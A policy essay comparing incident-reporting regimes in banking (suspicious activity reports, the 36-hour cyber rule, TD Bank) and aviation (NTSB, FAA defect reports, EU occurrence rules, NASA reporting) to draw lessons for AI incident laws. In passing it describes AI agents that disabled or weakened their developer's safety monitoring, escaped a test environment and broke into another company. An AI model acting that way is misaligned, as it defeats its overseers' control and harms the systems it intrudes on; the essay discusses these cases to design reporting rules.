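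Murphy and Stranlund tested the Kaplow–Shavell model on 180 students at the University of Massachusetts, in a study that became a book chapter in 2008. Each student ran an imaginary business and chose its probability of an accident, from 5% to 95%. Riskier choices earned more money. The software had a 60% chance of auditing each student and charged a $2.50 fine for any accident it found, so hiding an accident cost $1.50 on average.

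Every student played seven versions of the game. The first had no option to report. The other six offered a lower fine for reporting, and in three of these the student had to pay 20 cents to learn whether an accident had happened. The payment represented the cost of self-auditing, which can be large. Occidental Petroleum, for example, had to monitor 140,000 points at four of its plants.

| Version | Fine for reporting | Students who chose to report | Expected accidents | Expected audits |
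|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reporting option | – | – | 92 | 108 |
| Free knowledge of accidents | $2.35 | 21% | 83 | 96 |
| Free knowledge of accidents | $1.50 | 44% | 91 | 82 |
| Free knowledge of accidents | $0.97 | 65% | 112 | 61 |
| 20 cents to find out | $1.50 | 37% | 86 | 86 |
| 20 cents to find out | $0.97 | 52% | 99 | 73 |
| 20 cents to find out | $0.60 | 74% | 119 | 51 |

In line with the central prediction, when the fine for reporting equaled the average cost of silence, the number of accidents barely changed and audits fell by about a quarter. Cutting the fine further led to more reports but also more accidents, because students who planned to report took less care. When the fine was $0.97 and knowledge was free, those who chose to report accepted a 69% chance of an accident, compared with 50% for the others.

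Students also reported less often when they had to pay to find out. With the fine at $0.97 in both cases, 65% reported when the information was free and 52% when it cost 20 cents. This small charge reduced reporting by a fifth, which supports the worry that companies may avoid searching their logs.

Students did not always choose the cheaper option. About a fifth agreed to pay $2.35 to avoid an average loss of $1.50, and a third did not report when reporting was clearly cheaper. Murphy and Stranlund suspect that attitudes to risk explain some of this, but they did not measure those attitudes. Students also had to decide whether to report before they knew if an accident had occurred, whereas a company decides after an incident, when it knows how bad the incident looks.

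A second experiment examined whether making reporting compulsory matters. In *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling*, Friesen and Gangadharan (2012; journal version 2013) recruited 115 people at the University of Queensland. Participants played 30 rounds in which they chose how much to spend on avoiding accidents, and they had the option to report accidents in the last 20. The fine for a reported accident was A$12. An unreported accident carried a 50% chance of a A$15 fine, so hiding it cost less on average (A$7.50).

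In the voluntary group, the software asked the 59 participants after each accident whether they wanted to report it. The 56 in the compulsory group had to submit a report stating either "I had an accident" or "I did not have an accident". The fines and the chance of inspection were the same in both groups, so the only difference was that hiding an accident in the compulsory group required an explicit lie.

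Participants reported 20% of accidents in the compulsory group and 10% in the voluntary group. The difference was marginally significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.09) and significant at the 5% level in Friesen and Gangadharan's analysis of individual decisions. Almost half of all participants never reported an accident, and only five, all in the compulsory group, always did.

Friesen and Gangadharan had also given participants a chance to steal by having them solve number puzzles and pay themselves from an envelope of coins. A third took more than they had earned. Compulsory reporting raised the share of accidents reported from 5% to 18% among these participants, but made no statistically significant difference among the rest.

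This result suggests a simple improvement to the AI laws. A developer that conceals an incident now files nothing, which resembles the voluntary group's choice even though the law requires a report. If the regular summaries of internal risks had to include a signed statement that no reportable incident had occurred, someone would have to lie to conceal one. Prosecutors could also use the false statement, an effect the experiment didn't test.

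Introducing reporting may have made participants less careful. In 33% of the reporting rounds, they chose the option that was certain to lead to an accident, compared with 23% of the earlier rounds. But the reporting rounds always came last, so boredom or experience with the game could explain the change.

People are often much more honest than this. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants, who typically saw a private result, such as a die roll, and were paid according to what they reported. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and much larger payments made little difference. For Friesen and Gangadharan's participants, honesty meant admitting an accident and paying for it, which is closer to a company's position. But in both cases individuals decided alone, whereas a company's decision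 passes through managers and lawyers who may each feel only partly responsible.

### How a few large developers differ

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority chooses how often to examine people. Cal OES has no power to inspect a developer, so the chance of discovery depends on victims, employees, journalists and prosecutors. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models honest reporting by banks and makes this dependence on other sources explicit. Its proof requires the truth to emerge independently of what any one bank reports, for example through subpoenas or loan defaults.

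That condition often fails for AI incidents. If an agent breaks into another company, the victim may notice, but if it disables its own developer's monitoring, all the evidence may be on the developer's servers. The chance of discovery is therefore lowest for the near misses that officials would struggle most to learn about without a report from the developer.

The savings in the model also come from a large population, because confessions spare officials many examinations when there are 1,000 factories. If there were only ten AI developers, officials could examine every one, and the main benefit of a report would be early warning.

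Models with a single decision-maker leave out the fact that a company and its employees can have different reasons to report. Angelucci and Han, who model corporate crime, treat them as separate parties. They note that programs for corporate confessions often protect the employees involved as well, while programs for employees who report on their own are rare. An engineer who expects to lose her job over a mistake may hide it from a company that would have gained by disclosing it. A larger fine on the company might also make managers less receptive to bad news.

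Reporting that a model can do something dangerous also reveals its developer's progress to rivals, a problem polluters rarely face. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that decides whether to issue such a warning while a competitor decides whether to speed up its own research. The most advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often because they have the most to lose. Paying laboratories to issue warnings produces more of them but also makes each one more likely to accelerate the rival's research. A confidential channel can greatly reduce that reaction, which is an argument for keeping incident reports out of public records.

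Finally, the loss from exposure (L) could be very large for companies of this size. If a developer worth $500 billion expected a discovered cover-up to reduce its value by 1%, L would be $5 billion, and even a 1% chance of discovery would give silence an expected cost of $50 million. The fine would then have little effect on the decision to report. But share prices tend to recover soon after data breaches, and a developer that expects the same after a cover-up could decide to stay silent.

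## Bank reporting: suspicious activity and computer incidents

American banks must report customers whose transactions look criminal, and since 2022 they have also had to report serious failures of their own computer systems. The newer duty is more like the AI laws because it requires banks to report their own failures, while a report about a customer usually admits none. The older duty has produced a much larger record, with millions of confidential reports a year and a long debate about how many are needed.

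### From alert to filing

A bank must send a suspicious activity report to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) about suspicious transactions totaling $5,000 or more. The regulation, *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR), applies when the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to evade reporting rules. It also applies when a transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or doesn't fit the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

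A bank must also file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day, whether or not anything looks wrong. Splitting up cash transactions to avoid this report is a crime called structuring, which the bank must report as suspicious.

Suppose a gardening company usually takes in about $2,000 a week by card. From Monday, October 5, to Thursday, October 8, 2026, its owner deposits $9,400, $9,700, $9,200 and $9,500 in cash, one deposit a day. None of the deposits requires a currency report, but on Friday the bank's software flags the pattern.

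An analyst opens the alert on Wednesday, October 14. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), the amounts alone don't oblige the bank to file. The bank needs some reason to suspect that the owner was avoiding the $10,000 report. The analyst checks the account's history and calls the owner, who says he sold a truck and two mowers. A bill of sale for $38,000 would explain the cash but not the four trips to the bank. One analyst might assume the buyer paid in installments and close the case, while another might pass it to an investigator, who would review the evidence again and decide whether to file. The software's settings matter as much as the analyst's judgment, because if the software needed five such deposits to raise an alert, probably nobody would have looked.

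The bank must file a report within 30 calendar days of its "initial detection" of facts that may justify one. The report is due on November 8 if the alert counts as detection, or on November 13 if detection happened when the analyst understood what she was looking at. A bank that has not identified a suspect, perhaps because a thief used stolen login details, may take another 30 days to find one, but must file within 60 days of detection. If the crime needs immediate attention, such as a laundering scheme still in progress, the bank must also telephone law enforcement at once.

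Once the bank files a report, its staff may not reveal that it exists to the customer or any other outsider except the authorities. If a private litigant subpoenas the report, the bank must refuse to produce it and inform FinCEN. The ban covers the report but not the facts behind it. In September 2026, regulators confirmed that a bank may ask about the source of funds or tell a customer that it has restricted an account over suspected fraud, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

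The regulation also protects the bank and its employees from liability to anyone for making the report, so the gardener could not win damages for it if the bank's suspicion proved wrong. The bank must keep its supporting documents for five years and give them to investigators on request, so even a poorly written report can lead officials to the evidence. California's AI law does not give reporting developers this protection or Cal OES a right to the underlying records.

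### Millions of reports a year

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) shows that suspicious activity reports rose from 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022 to 4.6 million in 2023, 4.7 million in 2024 and 4.8 million in 2025. These totals include reports from casinos, securities brokers and other businesses. The same filers also submitted 21.5 million currency transaction reports in 2025.

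*Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, gives a lower total of 4.105 million for the calendar year, about 8% more than in 2024. The two totals cover different twelve-month periods, but that hardly explains a gap of 700,000, so the upward trend is safer to trust than either total. Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.193 million of the 4.105 million reports.

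Filing is also concentrated. In fiscal year 2024, the ten largest filers sent in about 45% of all suspicious activity reports, according to FinCEN.

For *Getting to Effectiveness*, the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed banks about their activity in 2017. The participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. They employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on preventing money laundering and complying with sanctions.

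Estimates of the time each report takes differ by a factor of ten. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* gives the Institute's average of 21.41 hours and FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours. The official figure leaves out important steps, such as reviewing alerts and building them into cases, according to a comment described in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*. If the Institute's average held for every bank and credit union, their 2025 reports took about 47 million hours, or a year's work for some 23,000 people. The Institute has a reason to prefer a high number, and its members may handle unusually complicated cases, but two hours would barely be enough for a case like the gardener's.

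### How often investigators use the reports

The available measures come from organizations with different views of the system. FinCEN collects the reports and publishes figures from the agencies that use them, while banks bear most of the cost. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has the least stake in what the measures show. Its best-known figure is about cash reports and appears in Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024).

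| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports that led investigators to contact the bank, 2017 | 4% at the median bank that kept records | Bank Policy Institute |
| New federal tax-crime investigations that began with a bank or similar report, fiscal 2025 | 11.7% | Internal Revenue Service, in FinCEN |
| New federal tax-crime investigations whose main subject appeared in at least one report, fiscal 2025 | 88.6% | Internal Revenue Service, in FinCEN |
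| FBI investigations of complex financial crime with links to reports, fiscal 2025 | 38.8% | FBI, in FinCEN |
| Surveyed database users who found the reports valuable, fiscal 2025 | 91% | FinCEN |
| Currency transaction reports that agencies opened in FinCEN's search portal, 2014–2023 | About 5.4% | GAO, in Reg Report |

The two tax-crime figures show why the debate is so confused. Investigators found a report about the main subject in 88.6% of cases, but a report started only about one case in nine. An investigator who already suspects a business owner will search the database and may well find a few old filings. The 88.6% figure includes such cases whether the filings added nothing or supplied the bank account that proved the case.

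The bank lobby's 4% figure probably understates use, because investigators can read a report without contacting the bank. Officials searched the database 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025. But five FBI programs counted only about 20,000 suspicious activity reports naming subjects of their investigations, equal to 0.4% of a year's filings. Other agencies also use the reports, so the true share is higher, but it would have to be many times higher for most reports to have been read.

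The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticizes FinCEN for presenting its user survey as proof of effectiveness. It argues that officials will naturally value free information, and that the survey does not show what they did with it. Cato also objects that officials search Americans' financial records without warrants. FinCEN itself warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness.

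GAO has repeatedly found that the government lacks the data to judge how useful the reports are. Law enforcement agencies usually don't track their usefulness, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022). A later GAO audit called for a consistent way to track the results of efforts against illicit finance. Another found that more than 85% of federal law enforcement agencies could search the database directly, but only 54% of state agencies and 1% of local ones could, according to American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*. Some reports may go unused because the officers who need them can't see them.

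Despite the low rates of use, defenders of the system make a good case that reports can be valuable together even if nobody acts on most of them. A bank that sees a retiree send $300,000 to a stranger abroad may know only about that one customer, while FinCEN can see customers at hundreds of banks doing the same. In September 2026, FinCEN identified about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity from 33,904 reports on investment scams run by foreign "scam centers", according to Morrison Foerster. A similar analysis, FinCEN's *Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion Linked to Suspected Human Smuggling*, identified warning signs such as payments along common migration routes. These totals measure activity that banks found suspicious, not money recovered or crimes stopped.

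FinCEN has better evidence of money recovered when a report leads directly to action. Its Rapid Response Program asks foreign authorities to freeze stolen funds. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million to the program, partner agencies froze $182.2 million, and $95.5 million went back to victims. The program made 392 referrals that year, compared with 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, and each referral was a request for a specific action.

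### Evidence of defensive filing

Takáts's model shows that heavy fines give banks a motive to file defensively. It is harder to prove that they do so, because the file rarely records what the bank really thought of a transaction.

In Adams & Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, a lawyer with earlier experience of the reporting system recalls that many reports rested on cash activity or on unusual but lawful conduct, and that some of this activity did not justify a report. This is one lawyer's recollection, but it matches the confusion that FinCEN and the banking regulators tried to clear up in October 2025, when they explained that deposits near $10,000 are not suspicious in themselves.

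The same guidance documents a clearer case of banks doing more than the law requires. In October 2000, FinCEN suggested that banks file a new report at least every 90 days if a customer's suspicious activity continued. Over the years, banks came to believe that they had to carry out a separate review of every customer they had reported. No regulation required these reviews, but FinCEN and the regulators took 25 years to tell banks so in writing. Until then, a bank that stopped the reviews would have taken a risk and gained nothing from it.

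Lack of feedback makes it hard for banks to stop over-reporting. The American Bankers Association, another industry lobby, complains that banks typically hear nothing after they file a report. A bank that never learns which reports helped investigators and which were useless has no basis for filing fewer useless ones. The Internal Revenue Service has a pilot project to give banks more feedback.

The Italian inspection study by Gara and colleagues suggests the opposite. A report that nobody follows up is also not necessarily defensive. The gardener might have been laundering money, and the town's only fraud detective might have been too busy with 60 other cases to investigate. In a fairer test, experienced investigators would grade a random sample of reports without knowing what happened to each one. The existing evidence supports the view that banks do unnecessary work, but it can't show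 what share of the 4.8 million reports is defensive.

### The rules since 2025

The October 2025 guidance removed some of that work without changing the regulation. A bank does not have to carry out the separate review after filing a report, or record why it decided not to file one. If it chooses to record its reasons, a short statement will usually be enough.

Dropping the record of a decision not to report saves time, but an examiner who later finds an unreported crime may not have a note showing whether the bank misjudged the case or never looked at it. There will be far fewer such decisions for AI incidents, so writing down the reason for each would take little effort and would give an auditor a starting point.

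In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a broader reform of banks' programs against money laundering. Treasury officials complained that the existing system too often measures success by the volume of policies and reports, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026). The proposal would have banks devote more resources to high-risk customers. A matching Federal Reserve proposal in July would have supervisors concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated or technical ones. In late October, people were still debating whether the overhaul would make supervision smarter or merely weaker, according to *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026).

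Treasury is also considering higher dollar thresholds and lighter treatment for customers a bank has known for a long time, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Doubling the thresholds for both cash reports and suspicious activity reports would have cut cash reports by 65% in 2018 but suspicious activity reports by only 21%, according to FinCEN analysis that GAO cites. Investment advisers, who were due to come under the suspicious activity rules, now have until January 1, 2028 to comply, as FinCEN notes in its April proposal.

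### TD Bank and the limits of a duty to report

In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy charges that included money laundering and failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program. It agreed to pay about $3 billion to several agencies. Federal prosecutors said the bank's automated system did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

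TD Bank had a duty to report suspicious activity throughout those years. But a transaction that software doesn't screen raises no alert, and without an alert, usually no analyst reviews the transaction or becomes suspicious, so the 30-day reporting period doesn't start. The bank had saved money on screening, the one step that the reporting deadline doesn't cover. Prosecutors could still act because American banks must also run an adequate monitoring program, and TD Bank's failure to do so was at the center of the case.

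The later changes at the bank came with enforcement. The settlement brought in outside monitors, and a regulator capped the assets of TD's American retail banks. If the bank now catches more laundering, these measures are the main reason, since it already had a duty to report.

Penalties don't always prevent further violations either. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services, a securities broker, $125 million for willful violations of the same body of law. FinCEN had fined the firm once before, for $14.5 million. Morrison Foerster describes the new fine as FinCEN's largest against a broker under these rules. The earlier fine may have been too small to deter a firm of that size, and state AI laws that cap the first penalty at $1 million could have the same problem.

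In another 2026 case, Swedbank agreed to pay $50 million to New York's Department of Financial Services for withholding information about its dealings with Mossack Fonseca, the law firm at the center of the 2016 Panama Papers leak. The penalty was for this lack of candor, not for any laundering. New York's AI office is part of the same department, so developers there will face an agency that has shown it will pursue incomplete answers. But the department began investigating only because of a leak, and the penalty came ten years later.

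### Whether stricter reporting changes banks or reduces crime

The Italian study remains the most useful evidence on banks' behavior, but it measures how supervision affects reporting and doesn't measure any effect on crime. American conviction figures don't show that effect either. In fiscal 2023 to 2025, an average of 88.6% of the tax-crime cases that investigators recommended for prosecution involved a report about the main subject, and these cases had a 98% conviction rate, but nobody knows how they would have ended without the reports.

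A current FinCEN order could help test the effect of a reporting duty. Along parts of the southwest border, money services businesses, such as check cashers and money transmitters, must report cash transactions of $1,000 to $10,000, below the national threshold. When FinCEN renewed the order in September 2026, it dropped counties in California and Arizona and narrowed the coverage in Texas and New Mexico to particular zip codes. A researcher could compare cash transactions and laundering cases in the areas that left the order with those in areas that stayed, before and after the change. The comparison would need care, because criminals can move their transactions to a nearby zip code and FinCEN presumably kept the areas that worried it most. It would still come closer to isolating the effect of the duty than counting searches does.

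### The 36-hour rule for computer incidents

Banks' other reporting duty has applied since May 1, 2022, and covers their own computer-security failures. Three federal bank regulators wrote the rule together: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Their *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021) contains the rule and their reasons for it.

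A bank must notify its main federal regulator if an incident actually harms a computer system or its data and has materially disrupted the bank, or is reasonably likely to. The disruption must affect services to a material share of customers, a business line whose failure would cause a material loss, or operations that matter to the country's financial stability. The rule applies whatever the cause, so a failed software upgrade that locks out customers across the country counts just as a ransomware attack does. Banks do not have to report a near miss that damages no system or data.

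The 36 hours begin when the bank determines that such an incident has occurred. The regulators first proposed starting the period when a bank "believed in good faith" that it had a reportable incident, but many commenters found that too subjective. The final rule allows the bank a reasonable time to work out what has happened, which could take longer at night or on a weekend. Some banks wanted 48 or 72 hours, and one commenter asked for at least five business days for banks with less than $20 billion in assets. The regulators kept 36 hours because the notice requires no analysis.

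A bank can notify its regulator by telephone or email. There is no form, and the only required content is that a notification incident has occurred. Suppose ransomware locks a bank's main system at 9 p.m. on a Friday, and managers determine at 10 a.m. on Saturday that customers can't use their accounts. The bank then has 36 hours, until 10 p.m. on Sunday, to notify its regulator. If the managers debated the matter until 10 a.m. on Monday before making that determination, the deadline would move to 10 p.m. on Tuesday, although the regulators could question whether they had taken a reasonable time.

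The regulators also generally don't expect to take action against a bank that gives notice by mistake, and they encourage banks in doubt to contact them. A bank therefore takes little regulatory risk by giving notice early, before it is sure that notice is required. The suspicious activity system protects banks from legal claims by customers, but reporting still takes work because each report needs a narrative and a file of evidence.

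The rule also covers the companies that run banks' technology. If one of them determines that an incident has disrupted, or is likely to disrupt, its services for four hours or more, it must alert every affected bank as soon as possible. An equivalent rule for AI would have required OpenAI to warn the owner of the Australian Medicare portal.

### Applying the banks' experience to AI

Millions of bank reports can be useful as a searchable collection even if most contain little detail. A state AI office that receives six reports a year has no such collection, so each report must contain much more detail. A brief first notice works for banks because their regulators already supervise them, can examine their records and know whom to call. Cal OES has none of these advantages. If California copied the 36-hour rule, it would also need to require a second report on causes and repairs, like the one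 in the EU's code of practice.

Starting the reporting deadline only when a company determines that an incident has occurred is also riskier for AI than for banking. If a bank is slow to classify an outage, customers complain and examiners are likely to ask about the delay. An AI developer whose agent quietly switched off a monitoring tool may face no such pressure, and could spend weeks deciding what the event was. The reasonable-belief test in Illinois suits that situation better.

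The most useful part of the suspicious activity test to borrow may be its treatment of unexplained behavior. Banks must report some transactions because they don't fit the customer and the bank can find no innocent reason for them. AI incidents are novel, so a list of known harms will keep missing them, but a company can recognize when it has looked for an explanation and failed to find one. OpenAI said this about the agents that weakened its safety monitoring in 2026. Under such a test, its lack of an explanation would have been a reason to report the incident rather than keep investigating in private.

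Such a trigger would need a limit, like the $5,000 threshold in the banks' rule, because developers can't fully explain much of what their models do. It could apply only when a model gets past a safety control or enters a system without permission. Developers could have 30 days from first detection for the search, but have to report by telephone at once if the danger was continuing. TD Bank's history suggests pairing the trigger with a duty to monitor models.

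## Aviation reporting: accidents, defects and lesser occurrences

In the United States, airlines must immediately report crashes and certain dangerous events to accident investigators, and manufacturers must report some defects to the regulator. The European Union also requires individual pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers to report less serious problems. A voluntary American system collects reports of mistakes that people might otherwise keep to themselves.

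Aviation is an attractive model for AI because commercial flying is very safe. But airlines also face independent investigators and regulators who can ground a fleet, so the safety record alone can't show how much reporting contributes to that safety.

### Accidents and listed incidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft accidents in the United States. Its rule, *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (eCFR), requires an aircraft's operator, usually the airline, to notify the nearest NTSB office "immediately, and by the most expeditious means available".

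An accident is an event between the first boarding and the last exit in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. If turbulence breaks a flight attendant's ankle, that counts as an accident even when the plane lands undamaged.

The operator must also give notice of certain serious incidents, many of which need not hurt anyone. They include:

- a fire in flight
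- a malfunction of the flight controls
- a crew member too ill or injured to work
- the loss of information from more than half of the cockpit displays
- an airliner landing on a taxiway or the wrong runway

Under the American state AI laws, a developer can have the equivalent of an in-flight fire and lawfully say nothing if nobody is hurt.

The first notice identifies the aircraft and pilot, gives the location and casualties, and describes the event as far as the operator knows. It doesn't have to explain the cause. After an accident, the operator must file a full report within 10 days, with a statement from each crew member who is well enough to write one. After a listed incident that is not an accident, the operator files a written report only if the NTSB asks for one.

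The operator must also preserve the wreckage, the flight recordings and its internal memos about the event. Until investigators take custody, it may disturb the wreckage only to rescue people, prevent further damage or protect the public. California's SB 53 has no comparable rule for a developer's logs, so routine deletion could destroy them before an official asks to see them.

### Defects that a manufacturer finds

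Under 14 CFR 21.3, a manufacturer must report to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) any failure, malfunction or defect in its product that it "determines" has resulted in one of a list of dangerous occurrences. It must also report defects that it determines could lead to one. The repair industry's trade association, ARSA (2023), reproduces the text of the rule.

The manufacturer must report a problem within 24 hours of determining that it is reportable, but the rule sets no time limit for making that determination. The rule also exempts problems that the manufacturer determines came from improper maintenance or use (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The FAA's guide, *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements*, describes the same sequence, in which the company investigates an event, decides whether it needs to report it, and then reports it.

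The FAA's *Aviation Safety (AVS) Service Difficulty Reporting System* (2024) also collects reports of failures in service that endangered an aircraft or could have. The FAA can therefore learn of a fault after it causes trouble in service, but the manufacturer may be the only one who knows about a fault that has caused no visible trouble.

### Europe's two 72-hour clocks

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, mechanics, controllers, ground crew and others to report an occurrence to their employer within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The employer then has 72 hours from when it becomes aware of the occurrence to notify the national authority or the EU's aviation safety agency, depending on which one certified the employer.

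Suppose two airliners nearly collide over Spain at 8 a.m. on Monday, June 7, 2027. One captain reports the incident to her airline at the deadline, 8 a.m. on Thursday, June 10. If the airline had not already heard about the incident, it has until 8 a.m. on Sunday, June 13, to tell the authority.

The airline must also analyze the event. If it finds a safety risk, it must send the authority any preliminary results and planned repairs by July 10, 30 days after the captain's report. Final results, where the authority requires them, are normally due within three months, by September 10. The airline must carry out any repairs it identifies and check that they work. If the authority thinks the response is inadequate, it must make sure the airline does more. SB 53 requires nothing comparable after a developer files its four items.

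The regulation's just culture rules protect people who report. An employer may not punish staff because of what a report reveals. States must generally not bring proceedings over inadvertent violations they know about only from a report, although national criminal law can override this protection. Neither protection covers willful misconduct or a severe and obvious disregard of risk.

These promises are only partly in effect. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) found that 11 member states had not appointed the body meant to enforce the just culture rules. Only 4 of 31 participants in an industry workshop knew of such a body in their country. Bjørn and Grønlykke (2025) interviewed 13 European airline captains for a student thesis and concluded that just culture had not yet reached its full potential for reporting.

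The whistleblower sections of the California and Illinois AI laws don't protect an engineer from discipline for admitting that her own mistake let an agent escape.

### Listed events and judgments of severity

The systems leave different amounts of judgment to the person or company reporting.

| System | Who reports | What triggers a report | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB notice | Aircraft operator | An accident or a listed serious incident | Immediate |
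| FAA defect report | Manufacturer | A defect it determines caused, or could cause, a listed occurrence | 24 hours from determination |
| EU occurrence report | Individual staff, then their employer | An event in a listed category that may represent a significant risk | 72 hours each |
| Voluntary report to NASA | Anyone | None; reporting is optional | 10 days, to qualify for a waiver of penalties |

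A list of reportable events lets an airline decide quickly whether to report. An airline whose plane catches fire in the air doesn't have to estimate how close it came to disaster before calling the NTSB, and it can't use an optimistic estimate to justify not reporting.

But lists of reportable incidents go out of date. The NTSB amended its rule to make operators report more kinds of incident (*Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, 2010). Lists also can't remove judgment entirely. For example, a collision-avoidance warning is reportable only if the crew needed to follow it to avert a "substantial risk" of collision.

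A severity test can cover events that nobody thought to list, but reporters may disagree about what qualifies. The EU tries to limit this disagreement by combining its "significant risk" test with a detailed list of occurrences. Even so, when the Commission's evaluators asked 71 people in the field whether all dangerous occurrences were being reported, only 45 thought so. The evaluators attributed part of this doubt to the difficulty of telling which occurrences pose a significant risk.

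A list of reportable AI incidents could include an agent reaching the internet from a closed test environment, whether or not the developer considered the incident dangerous. This rule would have applied to what an OpenAI team saw in May 2026, about six weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The 737 MAX alert

Boeing's handling of a faulty warning on its 737 MAX shows how a manufacturer's own judgment can keep a regulator uninformed for more than a year. The angle-of-attack disagree alert tells pilots when two sensors give conflicting readings of the angle at which the plane meets the air. It should have worked on every MAX, but the software activated it only if an airline had bought an optional indicator, according to Fox Business' *Boeing knew of Max software issue for a year before telling airlines*.

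| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2017 | Boeing began delivering the MAX |
| August 2017 | Boeing found that the alert did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft |
| November 2017 | Boeing apparently decided to put off the software fix until 2020 |
| October 2018 | A Lion Air MAX crashed, killing 189 people |
| November 6–7, 2018 | Boeing and the FAA issued notices describing the alert as working only with the optional indicator |
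| November 2018 | Boeing told the FAA that its engineers had found the fault in 2017 |
| December 2018 | A Boeing safety review board again concluded that the fault was not a safety issue |
| March 2019 | A second MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, and regulators grounded the model |
| May 2019 | Boeing publicly described the history of the fault |

The House Transportation Committee's *DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA* gives the August date, and Rep. Rick Larsen's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Seek Answers About Delayed Notice* reports the decision to delay the fix. The committee dates Boeing's disclosure to October 2018, after the Lion Air crash, but AINonline's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019) places it after the two notices in November. Either way, the FAA learned of the fault more than a year after Boeing did, and Boeing kept building planes with the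 fault in the meantime.

Boeing's technical experts judged that the missing alert did not affect safety or operation. They followed the company's "standard process", according to the statement quoted in AirlineRatings' *Boeing knew of 737 MAX indicator problem in 2017*. Aviation Today (2019) reported that senior leaders took no part in the review and learned of the fault only after the Lion Air crash.

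That judgment may have been right, since an FAA review board later rated the fault "low risk", according to Claims Journal's *Boeing Held Off for Months on Disclosing Faulty Alert on 737 Max* (2019). The two crashes killed 346 people, but a letter from House members DeFazio and Larsen names a different system, the flight-control software MCAS, as one of the main systems that led to them. The FAA still criticized Boeing's silence, saying that earlier communication with airlines "would have helped to reduce or eliminate possible confusion".

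Southwest, the largest operator of the MAX, learned of the fault in November 2018 and then added the optional indicator to its planes, according to WJCT's *Boeing Knew About 737 Max Sensor Problem Before Plane Crash In Indonesia*. The crash may have influenced that decision as much as the notice did.

If Boeing's experts sincerely concluded that the fault could not cause a listed occurrence, the FAA's 24-hour period for defect reports arguably never began. DeFazio and Larsen instead alleged that Boeing had built planes that did not match the FAA-approved design and had concealed this from the agency, airlines and pilots. They also asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to review why the FAA had not acted against Boeing.

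A simpler rule requiring a report whenever a standard cockpit alert failed to work on delivered aircraft would have avoided the argument about safety, and the FAA could have made its own assessment in 2017. The FAA might have agreed with Boeing, but it could also have told airlines which planes lacked the alert.

### Telling NASA about a mistake

Pilots have reason not to report their own mistakes, since the FAA can fine them or suspend their licenses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. The investigation revealed that parts of the aviation system were not sharing information with each other, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The FAA set up a voluntary reporting program the next year.

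The FAA soon arranged for the space agency NASA to receive the reports, because NASA doesn't punish pilots. Anyone, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics, may report an actual or potential safety problem. NASA can contact the reporter for more detail before returning the part of the form that identifies them. It keeps no copy of that part, and it removes names and other identifying details from the report. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), nobody has breached this confidentiality under NASA's management.

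The FAA may not use these reports to punish people, except where they concern accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for a violation it discovers some other way if the reporter meets all of these conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime, accident or lack of qualification or competency
- the FAA had not found the reporter in violation during the previous five years
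- the reporter sent NASA an account within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have

Suppose a pilot mistakenly climbs 500 feet above her assigned altitude and reports it to NASA that evening. If a controller also tells the FAA, the agency may still find that she broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her license. It could impose either penalty if she had done it deliberately or had another violation three years earlier.

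This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA tells people not to submit reports about them, and forwards any it receives to the responsible agencies with the reporter's name attached. The program doesn't replace any mandatory report.

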